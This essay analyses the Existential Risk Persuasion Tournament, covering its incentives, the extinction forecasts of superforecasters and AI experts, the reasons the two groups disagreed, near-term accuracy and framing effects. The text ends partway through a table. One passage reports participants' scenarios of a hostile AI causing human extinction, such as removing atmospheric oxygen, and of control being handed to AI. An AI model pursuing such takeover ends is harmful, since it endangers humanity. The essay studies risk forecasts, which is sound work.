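The organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 based on accuracy under a proper scoring rule. They also paid cash prizes to the people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants separately predicted the superforecasters' and the experts' answers.

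Participants earned nothing for their own long-range probabilities, which are the figures FRI's report mainly uses. Hadshar counts the incentives as an advantage of the XPT over earlier surveys, but they affected these figures only indirectly. Participants could give 10% as their own forecast and predict that others would say 1%, so they had no financial reason to conform. Apart from the prizes for good arguments, they also had no financial reason to get their own number right. The headline figures are best read as answers to an unpaid survey from people who had spent far longer on the questions than most survey respondents do.

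If the organisers score the question about extinction by 2030 on the outcome, like other questions for that year, forecasters can be paid for it only if they survive. That could have lowered the forecasts for 2030, though the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI by then was already one in a million.

### The long-range forecasts

For the question about extinction from AI, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by each date. A catastrophe meant that ">10% of humans die within 5 years". The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median expert gave 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For a catastrophe from any cause, they gave 9% and 20%, respectively.

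Hadshar gives these medians by date and cause. The AI experts' figures come from the 29 or 30 participants who specialised in AI, a smaller group than the one that produced the experts' totals.

| Event and cause | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, any cause | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Extinction, AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
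| Extinction, AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction, non-human causes such as asteroids | Superforecasters | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| Catastrophe, any cause | Superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| Catastrophe, AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
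| Catastrophe, nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |

Funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens could spread dangerous ideas, so the organisers asked about pandemics this severe only in a separate survey afterwards. The superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction by 2100 were 0.01% from engineered pathogens and 0.0018% from natural ones.

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing each extinction median by the matching catastrophe median suggests that they expected roughly 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with 2% of nuclear ones.

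For the AI experts, the same division gives 25%. The two groups' probabilities that AI would cause a catastrophe differed by a factor of 5.6, but their probabilities that such a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone differed by a factor of only 1.4.

The AI experts and superforecasters also disagreed less about later dates, at least in relative terms. The experts' forecast of extinction caused by AI was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100. Part of the dispute was evidently about how soon AI could become dangerous enough to cause extinction.

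Superforecasters and experts gave almost the same probability, about 0.004%, that asteroids and other causes outside human control would lead to extinction by 2100. Karger took this as a sign that experts do not simply exaggerate every small probability. But both groups could start from the rate of past impacts, and people who start from the same rate will tend to agree whether or not they can judge an unprecedented danger. Forecasters have less history to go on with nuclear weapons, and there the specialists put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' figure.

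The superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and non-human causes add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. Medians for separate causes do not have to add up to the median for the total. If three forecasters each put a different cause at 1% and the other two causes at zero, every cause has a median of zero and the total has a median of 1%. But this can't explain much of the gap if the same people worry about every cause, as they tended to in the XPT. The superforecasters may have left room for causes that nobody had named, or they may have entered a round 1% without adding up their other forecasts.

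Ord's estimates for the century to 2120 are much higher, partly because they cover more than extinction. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe at one in six from all causes and one in ten from AI. Hadshar's claim that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between the risks is roughly true of nuclear war and natural causes, but not of AI, which Ord rates 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

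### What the two groups disagreed about

Each team summarised its members' arguments, and Hadshar collected the arguments about AI. Sceptics often argued that killing all but 5,000 people would be extraordinarily difficult. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about 10,000 people worldwide belong to tribes with no outside contact. Another compared such people to raccoons, arguing that a hostile AI would have no reason to hunt them down because they pose no threat to it.

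Participants who were more worried replied that an AI might kill people without hunting them down. For example, it might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet to suit its computers. They also expected advanced AI to invent weapons nobody has thought of, and thought that a single careless developer could cause a disaster.

This exchange addressed the smaller part of the disagreement. The groups' medians were far apart on how likely AI is to kill a tenth of humanity, but close on how likely such a catastrophe is to end in extinction. The difficulty of reaching remote tribes is a good reason to think that a catastrophe would stop short of extinction, but it has little bearing on whether one will happen.

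Sceptics expected regulators to keep AI away from critical systems, and thought AI might help to make other AI safe. Their opponents expected companies and governments to hand control to AI because doing so would be much more efficient, and doubted that safety research was keeping up.

The groups were closer on how capable AI would become. The median expert in the field expected an AI system to have a long list of advanced abilities by 2046, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave only 2% to 3%. Karger suggested that superforecasters expected society to absorb AI gradually and under regulation, which would explain their low forecasts of both growth and disaster.

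In a survey after the tournament, participants were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The term meant AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, or something that transformed the world as much. Under this assumption, the median probability of extinction by 2100 among respondents rose from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from 2% to 6% for AI experts.

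Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate of the risk from AI if they assume it will arrive by then. But the tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the survey question was about "the probability of human extinction", with no cause named. The superforecasters had already given 1% for extinction from any cause, so some or even all of the apparent increase could come from the difference in wording.

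Despite their different forecasts, the groups would have divided resources in similar ways. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. The one exception was a question about dividing $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on prevention. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave nuclear weapons the largest share of this money and AI the second largest. They may have thought that AI was neglected in 2022, but not that it was the greater danger.

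### Why so few people changed their minds

The organisers had hoped that four months of argument would bring the groups' forecasts together. In the first, private forecasts of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap had narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

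Even this movement may not have come from persuasion. Karger noted that news about AI safety during the tournament could have reassured the experts. The change is statistically significant if the forecasts are independent, but participants had spent months discussing them. Forecasts on most other questions moved even less.

One explanation is that they never debated properly. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions. In his account, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *The Extinction Tournament*, he says he would rather have focused on a few central disputes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters thought recent progress was the same hype that had preceded earlier disappointments, and McCluskey could not get them to look closely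 enough to see why this time might be different.

Other participants described similar problems in comments on FRI's announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, then often waited more than a week for a reply and by then no longer remembered the details well. Their team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and many of the notes seemed hastily written. Another wanted to set up calls and doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated subjects.

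Karger had read many of the exchanges as they happened and agreed that the quality varied. Some were excellent and others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". Often, an expert cited Ord's book, a superforecaster dismissed it as one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion stopped there. Karger would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure.

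But Karger also pointed out that critics can say of any study that people should have thought for longer, and that XPT participants put in more effort than those in earlier studies of these risks. The organisers' best answer is a smaller follow-up project in which people spent much longer discussing AI alone and still barely converged, so a lack of time probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

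A different explanation is that participants had publicly committed to their views. The Delphi method, a way of combining expert opinions, keeps people anonymous throughout so that they can change their minds without embarrassment. The XPT did not require anonymity after the first stage. The organisers later wrote that this "may have been a mistake", according to *Deep Analysis*, a comparison of two versions of their paper by the AI model Claude. One participant thought that strong team identities had also encouraged stubbornness. But if most usernames were as anonymous as the other participant remembered, stricter anonymity might not have changed much.

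In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest a less flattering explanation, that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when the outcome was less likely to embarrass them. Ideal Bayesians would have treated a well-informed opponent's considered estimate as evidence and moved towards it. In support, the researchers report that the people most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried other participants were about the distant dates.

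The pattern fits motivated reasoning, but it also has a more innocent explanation. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it surpasses people has no reason to make an unusual forecast for 2024. Karger made much the same point to Rodriguez and Harris. Near the start of a curve, someone who expects it to shoot up and someone who expects it to flatten will predict similar values for the next few points. People also commonly overestimate how many others share their opinions, whether or not those opinions are right. Sceptics were just as free to believe what they liked about 2100, since they couldn't soon be proved wrong either.

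### Shared pessimism and skill at predicting others

Participants who forecast a high risk from AI also tended to forecast high risks from disease and nuclear weapons. Critics took this as a sign that the answers reflected temperament. Karger thought the pattern might reflect a coherent belief about how fragile or resilient the world is, since the same governments would have to respond to every threat. The risks could also share a cause if advances in AI made biological or nuclear attacks more likely. Karger conceded that he could not tell from the data whether these explanations or plain optimism and pessimism accounted for the pattern.

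Whatever its cause, the correlation makes the XPT weaker evidence about any single risk, because a high forecast for AI may reflect the forecaster's general view of the world as much as their knowledge of AI.

The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks themselves. Hadshar compares the top fifth of each group with the group as a whole:

| AI risk by 2100 | All superforecasters | Top fifth (16 people) | All AI experts | Top fifth (5 people) |
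|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who understand others' views are also better judges of the risk, the lower figures deserve more weight. Hadshar mentions some evidence that skill at reciprocal scoring is associated with accuracy on short-term questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for questions about 2100. The comparison for experts is also based on only five people.

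Caution is also warranted because superforecasters scored better than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. The two groups predicted experts' answers about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

The scoring may also have favoured low forecasts. Suppose the median to be predicted is 0.4%. A guess of 0.04% misses by 0.36 percentage points and a guess of 4% misses by 3.6, although both are wrong by a factor of ten. If the XPT squared the distance, as the 2021 experiments on reciprocal scoring did, the penalty for the higher guess would be 100 times as large. Worried people who assumed that others were nearly as worried would then have scored much worse than sceptics who were wrong by the same factor.

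### Who the experts were and who left

About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider preventing extinction a priority. McCluskey, who dealt with only a small fraction of the participants, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

A commenter on FRI's announcement suggested that the tournament's format had selected unusual experts. Superforecasters enter tournaments as a hobby, but working scientists would not normally spend four months debating existential risk with strangers. Those who agree to may be more open than their colleagues to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The commenter proposed testing participants' personalities and recruiting academics from unrelated fields for comparison.

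Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts were a "convenience sample" that did not represent any larger population, and that they were younger on average than most people would expect. Karger would prefer to choose experts from a defined list, as surveys of AI researchers do when they invite authors of computer science papers.

Selection could also have biased the results in the other direction. Karger suspected that some of the most worried experts had been too busy working on the risks to take part. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks were negligible, so those who took part may have been more worried than average. Karger was not very concerned about the experts because their estimates resembled those in earlier studies. But people also chose whether to answer those studies, so the resemblance is limited evidence that the experts were representative.

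Also, 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Of the 111 people who completed all four stages, 72 were superforecasters and 39 were experts.

Karger called this a big problem for measuring how far people had changed their minds, but not for the final medians. Hadshar's table supports the second point. It counts 88 superforecasters, 16 more than finished, so the medians must include people who left early. But those people missed some of the debate, which makes the medians a poorer test of what argument can achieve. For a later study of nuclear risk, FRI surveyed 100 experts instead of asking them to spend months on an online platform.

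The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, released two assessments of the XPT report in the summer of 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. According to *Deep Analysis*, they criticised the choice of experts, the lack of training for participants, possible bias from the dropouts and the statistical methods. The organisers did not reply in writing. The version of the report they published in 2025 added a comparison with the Delphi method and a link to the data, but no formal analysis of the dropouts.

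One statistical complaint was that the confidence intervals did not properly capture the uncertainty. For the superforecasters' forecast of extinction by 2100, the top of the 95% interval is only about twice the bottom. This interval shows how precisely the XPT measured the median superforecaster's opinion. A reader could easily mistake it for the plausible range of the true risk, but that range might be far wider.

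The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after participants stopped updating their forecasts. Alexander tried to correct for this using Metaculus, where the forecast of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later. If the superforecasters had raised their forecast in the same proportion, it would have reached about 5%. Alexander doubted they would have raised it that much, since most of them already expected human-level AI by 2100 and disagreed mainly about what would follow. When FRI went back to a few participants in May 2023, most had not changed their minds.

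Alexander also compared the XPT with Metaculus on catastrophes from any cause. In the summer of 2022, Metaculus users gave a 30% chance that the population would fall by a tenth, while the superforecasters gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Counting net losses instead of deaths should make the Metaculus forecast slightly lower, not higher. Alexander guessed that Metaculus attracts people who already worry about such risks.

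Karger warned against splitting the difference between superforecasters and experts, because the true risk could lie above or below both groups' estimates. Short-range results have not settled which group to trust either, since FRI found no link between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about extinction, as it reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

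## How the tournament's short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the XPT had resolved. FRI scored the forecasts and announced the results that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Participants had forecast at most about three years ahead.

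### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

Four of the questions concerned well-known tests of AI. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests the comprehension of long passages. The fourth question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. FRI gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

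| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 32 times that amount, and the median expert 60 times.

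The superforecasters were further off than the experts on AI but closer on climate technology, as one would expect of people who generally assume that things change slowly. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) had warned that assuming "things will change more slowly than you think" often helps with short-term questions but may mislead people about the long term. On AI, this assumption would have misled forecasters within three years.

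### How accurate the groups were overall

Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile of the XPT.

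However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

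Neither rule helps forecast human extinction. Assuming no change gives a risk of zero, and there is no trend to extend because humans have never gone extinct.

### Whether the best forecasters were more worried

FRI had hoped to use the short-term results to judge the long-term forecasts. If the most accurate participants had consistently given higher or lower estimates of extinction risk than everyone else, that would have been a reason to move towards their view.

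FRI divided the participants into four groups by short-term accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of the risks by 2100. It also calculated the correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of each risk. All the correlations were close to zero, meaning little or no linear relationship, and none was statistically significant. The short-term results therefore gave no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 1% for extinction by 2100 over the experts' 6%, or the reverse.

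One likely reason is that participants disagreed too little about the near future. FRI's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that they agreed significantly more about near-term AI outcomes than about the risks from AI. Two people who put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and 10% might therefore have given the same forecast for the MATH benchmark and received the same score.

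Combining the subjects could also have hidden a relationship between accuracy and worry about AI. Forecasters who expected every technology to advance quickly would have done better on the AI questions and worse on those about hydrogen and carbon capture. If they were also more worried about AI, these results could have cancelled out in the overall score.

### How much 38 questions can reveal

Even without these problems, the test could have missed a modest relationship. With 169 participants, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.15 before it is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Luck also affects each person's score, which weakens any correlation with it:

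observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores due to skill)

If skill accounts for 30% of the variation in scores on these 38 questions and luck for the rest, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.14, which FRI would probably not have detected. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.27, which FRI probably would have detected. The result is therefore good evidence against a strong relationship but not against a weak one.

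Questions about unlikely events add little information when the events do not happen. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 5%, and the answer is "no", their Brier scores differ by only 0.0024. If the Olympiad result is treated as a yes-or-no question that resolved "yes", forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% get scores that differ by 0.12, about 50 times as much. A few surprises can therefore decide which forecasters score better overall.

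The surprises about AI were also closely related. For each of the four tests, dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' shows how strongly the result favours the experts' view of AI progress. If the results were independent, the combined odds would be

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

to one in the experts' favour. But all four results depended on how quickly AI models improved, and anyone who misjudged that was likely to miss on every test. Treated as a single surprise of average size, they favour the experts by only about three to one. These odds also concern the pace of AI progress, and the step from there to extinction needs a separate argument.

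### Forecasts of AI since the tournament

The XPT ended just before the release of ChatGPT, so its participants had some excuse for underestimating AI. Later forecasters had seen much more progress but still expected too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd is a member of FRI's LEAP panel and had expected faster progress than most other panelists. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

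Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours. AI reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the companies passed that figure by July.

In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders overestimated it only slightly. The comparison uses one forecaster's selection of results rather than a systematic sample, but the errors are large and mostly in the same direction.

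The biggest surprise was in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of its Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions it published in 2000. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year.

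OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers and announced the next day that every step was valid.

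Events with a 5% probability should happen one time in 20, so this miss alone would not discredit the forecasters. But bad luck is a much less convincing explanation when so many other forecasts were wrong in the same direction.

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach many different milestones, and Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, judged their timing about right overall. Open Philanthropy found no general bias towards fast or slow progress in an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI. An analyst therefore can't correct today's forecasts by multiplying them by a fixed factor. Todd's explanation is that AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

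### When a wrong forecast gets a good score

LEAP panelists also forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance at about 20% for 2030. The proofs of 2026 do not settle the question, because a solution counts only once the Clay institute recognises it. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

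Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained in FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the waiting period almost ruled out a "yes" by 2027. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2% forecast will almost certainly get an excellent Brier score, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. The score will reflect how carefully Mayland read the rules, which is a real forecasting skill but has little to do with judging AI.

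Even the question for 2030 could resolve "no". The institute took seven years after publication to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium Problem solved before 2026. If it takes about as long with the new proofs, it will recognise them in 2033 or later.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has different rules. It requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may not count, because Alpöge worked with Claude. The question's 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035.

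### Does underestimating AI mean underestimating the risk?

The case for raising estimates of extinction risk starts from a simple product:

P(AI causes extinction) = P(AI becomes powerful enough in time) × P(it causes extinction, if it does)

Forecasters who underestimate how fast AI will improve will make the first term too small, so their estimate of the risk will be too low unless they make the second term too large. The people who were more worried about AI have also predicted its progress better. In the XPT, experts came closer than superforecasters on all four AI tests and gave higher estimates of the risk. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also notes that AI experts, including many safety advocates, have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters.

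Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined forecasts from another worried group. Half the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Their forecasts of AI benchmark scores for 2025 were mostly about right, but were too low for Cybench, a test of hacking ability.

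But correcting the forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive would not remove most of the disagreement in the XPT. When both groups were asked to assume that it would arrive by 2070, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was still six times the superforecasters'.

The surprises could still affect the second term. If AI arrives in 2028 instead of 2060, regulators will have far less time to prepare, and people will face the danger for more of the century. Forecasters who gave a low estimate because they expected a slow transition should raise it.

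The opposing argument is that extinction depends on much more than what AI can do. Companies and governments would have to give AI dangerous powers or fail to stop it from taking them, and attempts to contain the damage would have to fail. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with excellent records on AI capabilities have done much worse on politics, geopolitics and culture. Nardo's example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario written in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote "AI 2027". It correctly anticipated chatbots, AI agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but most of its political and cultural predictions were wrong.

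Todd's comparison also somewhat supports this view. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total economic output or employment by now, and they were right. AI capabilities have advanced much faster than expected but have not yet changed the economy as a whole, which fits the superforecasters' expectation of gradual adoption. This is only modest evidence about extinction, however, because a few AI systems could become dangerous quickly even if the economy adjusts slowly.

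The record is strong evidence against low estimates of extinction risk that relied on AI remaining weak for decades. It is much weaker evidence against low estimates from forecasters who expected powerful AI but thought people would keep it under control.

### What resolves in 2030

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. The AI questions cover the date of the first publicly known advanced AI system, American spending on computer research, employment in rich countries and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. The climate questions cover global temperatures, the share of electricity from wind and solar power, and the same climate technologies that participants overestimated before. Other questions cover deaths from nuclear weapons and international health emergencies that kill at least 10,000 people. Both groups expected about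 two such emergencies by 2030.

One question asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on the dangers of advanced AI, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, which would be very weak evidence that they forecast more accurately.

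The questions about extinction by 2030 will be even less informative if humanity survives. AI experts and superforecasters both thought AI so unlikely to cause extinction by then that survival would shift the odds between their forecasts by only about one part in 5,000. FRI will learn more by repeating its comparison of accuracy with risk estimates, using forecasts made about eight years ahead. The groups' views of AI had more time to diverge over that period, so the scores may distinguish people who agreed about 2024 but not about 2100.

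## How wording, answer format and averaging change the estimate

Scores on short-term forecasts have not shown whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. Some people also give very different numbers when researchers ask for the answer in another format, so it is unclear how high they think the risk is.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

Alongside the XPT, FRI surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. They answered in percentages, as the tournament's participants did. Their median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100, close to the experts' 6%, and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

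FRI then tried another format on the same sample. It showed people ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then had to fill in X to complete the statement that there is a "1-in-X" chance of extinction by 2100. The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Compared with the percentages, the answers had fallen by factors of

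(1/20) ÷ (1/15,000,000) = 750,000

(1/50) ÷ (1/30,000,000) = 600,000

The median for AI risk was 40% of the median for total risk in the first format and 50% in the second, so the ratio barely changed. The graduates apparently had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but almost no idea of how large the danger is.

One explanation is that answering in percentages pushes estimates up. People mostly see percentages in contexts such as election forecasts, so 1% may already seem to mean "almost impossible". Errors near zero are also lopsided, since someone who believes the chance is 0.01% can overshoot by several percentage points but undershoot by only 0.01 percentage points. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, describe this "end-of-scale effect" as one reason people's forecasts are not extreme enough.

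The rival explanation is that the examples of rare events lowered people's answers. When people estimate an unfamiliar number, they often start from one they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Both medians are within a factor of three of the 1 in 10 million chance given for a newborn becoming president.

The "1 in X" format might lower answers even without examples. Pighin et al. (2023) describe research in which more people said they would cancel a trip over a "1 in 13" chance of infection than over a "10 in 130" chance. If this format makes a risk feel larger, someone who is only slightly worried has to choose a larger X to convey that. But this effect alone seems unlikely to change an answer 600,000-fold.

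FRI changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so its results cannot separate the two effects. An experiment with four groups could separate them. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in the form "1 in X". In each pair, one group would see examples of rare events and the other would see common ones, such as rolling a five with a die. If people answering in percentages also gave tiny answers after seeing lightning deaths listed as 0.0003%, the examples would be the cause.

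The percentage format did not stop the graduates from giving answers below 1%. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 0.001% by 2030 and 1% by 2050.

The answers in the other format were almost certainly too low. The graduates gave 1 in 15 million for all causes together, while the XPT superforecasters gave 0.0043%, roughly 650 times as much, for asteroids and other non-human causes alone. This is a good reason to reject the graduates' figure, but it does not show that 5% is right.

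### Asking for a year or a number of births

FRI also asked the graduates when humanity would go extinct and how many more people would be born. As the Forecasting Research Institute and Williams report, the median answers were the year 2500 and 9 billion births from 2023 onwards. These can be turned into rough probabilities by assuming that the respondents meant even odds, that the yearly risk is constant and that births continue at about 130 million a year:

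| Form of the answer | Median answer | Implied chance of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| "1 in X", after examples | 1 in 15 million | 0.000007% |
| Percentage | 5% | 5% |
| Year of extinction | 2500 | 11% |
| Number of future births | 9 billion | 54% |

The last figure depends on the birth rate, but lower birth rates cannot fully explain it. The post cites a projection in which women have only 1.2 children on average, yet at least 10 billion more people are born before 2200. Under that projection, the graduates' answer would still imply at least a 26% chance of extinction by 2100.

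Few of them probably meant that. One reader of the post suspected that people had imagined an extinction and guessed its year, without thinking about probabilities. The number of future births is even harder to guess, and anyone thinking of the present population might have given a similar number.

### Whether experts are less affected

FRI ran its "1 in X" follow-up on the public, not on the XPT's experts or superforecasters. There is reason to expect a smaller effect on those two groups, because many of the experts already had considered views about these risks and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. When asked for percentages, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2030 at one in a million, so superforecasters were willing to give very small numbers.

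Their answers are also more consistent with each other. The median superforecaster expected extinction in the year 15,000, which implies a 0.4% chance by 2100 if the yearly risk is constant, compared with their direct answer of 1%. The median expert's answer was 6261, which implies 1.3%, compared with their direct answer of 6%. In both cases the direct answer is higher, as it should be for anyone who thinks this century is unusually dangerous.

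However, a much smaller effect could still matter a lot. If the change of format lowered AI experts' 3% estimate for extinction caused by AI by half as many powers of ten as it lowered the public's estimate, the 3% would become 0.004%. If it lowered the experts' estimate by a tenth as many, the 3% would become 0.8%.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues doubt that showing AI researchers examples of rare events would radically lower their estimates, because researchers who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates. This is weak evidence, since people already worried about AI have more reason to think about the risks.

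In September 2023, Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) proposed testing how well people handle such small numbers, in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. They suggested checking whether top forecasters contradict themselves and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer. They also considered asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than that of, say, a lightning strike. Such comparisons could anchor answers in the same way as the graduates' examples unless researchers varied them. FRI researchers have since said they are building tests of framing into LEAP. The XPT's figures for experts still come only from the percentage format.

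One commenter on the post suggested asking forecasters first for the power of ten (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, for example) and then for a more precise estimate. The commenter also wanted forecasters to see what their answers implied. Someone who gave 1% for all biological risks and 0.8% for natural pandemics would see that they had attributed 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics.

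There is a good case for replacing percentages. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that frequencies may be more useful for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals. But it warns against comparing "1 in X" figures, because readers may think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500. Asking for a number of chances in a million would avoid both problems, but examples could still influence the answers.

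### Four versions of a question to AI researchers

Wording can also shift the answers of specialists. In the fall of 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those it had contacted. Grace and colleagues randomly gave respondents one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

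| Cause and deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances", no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
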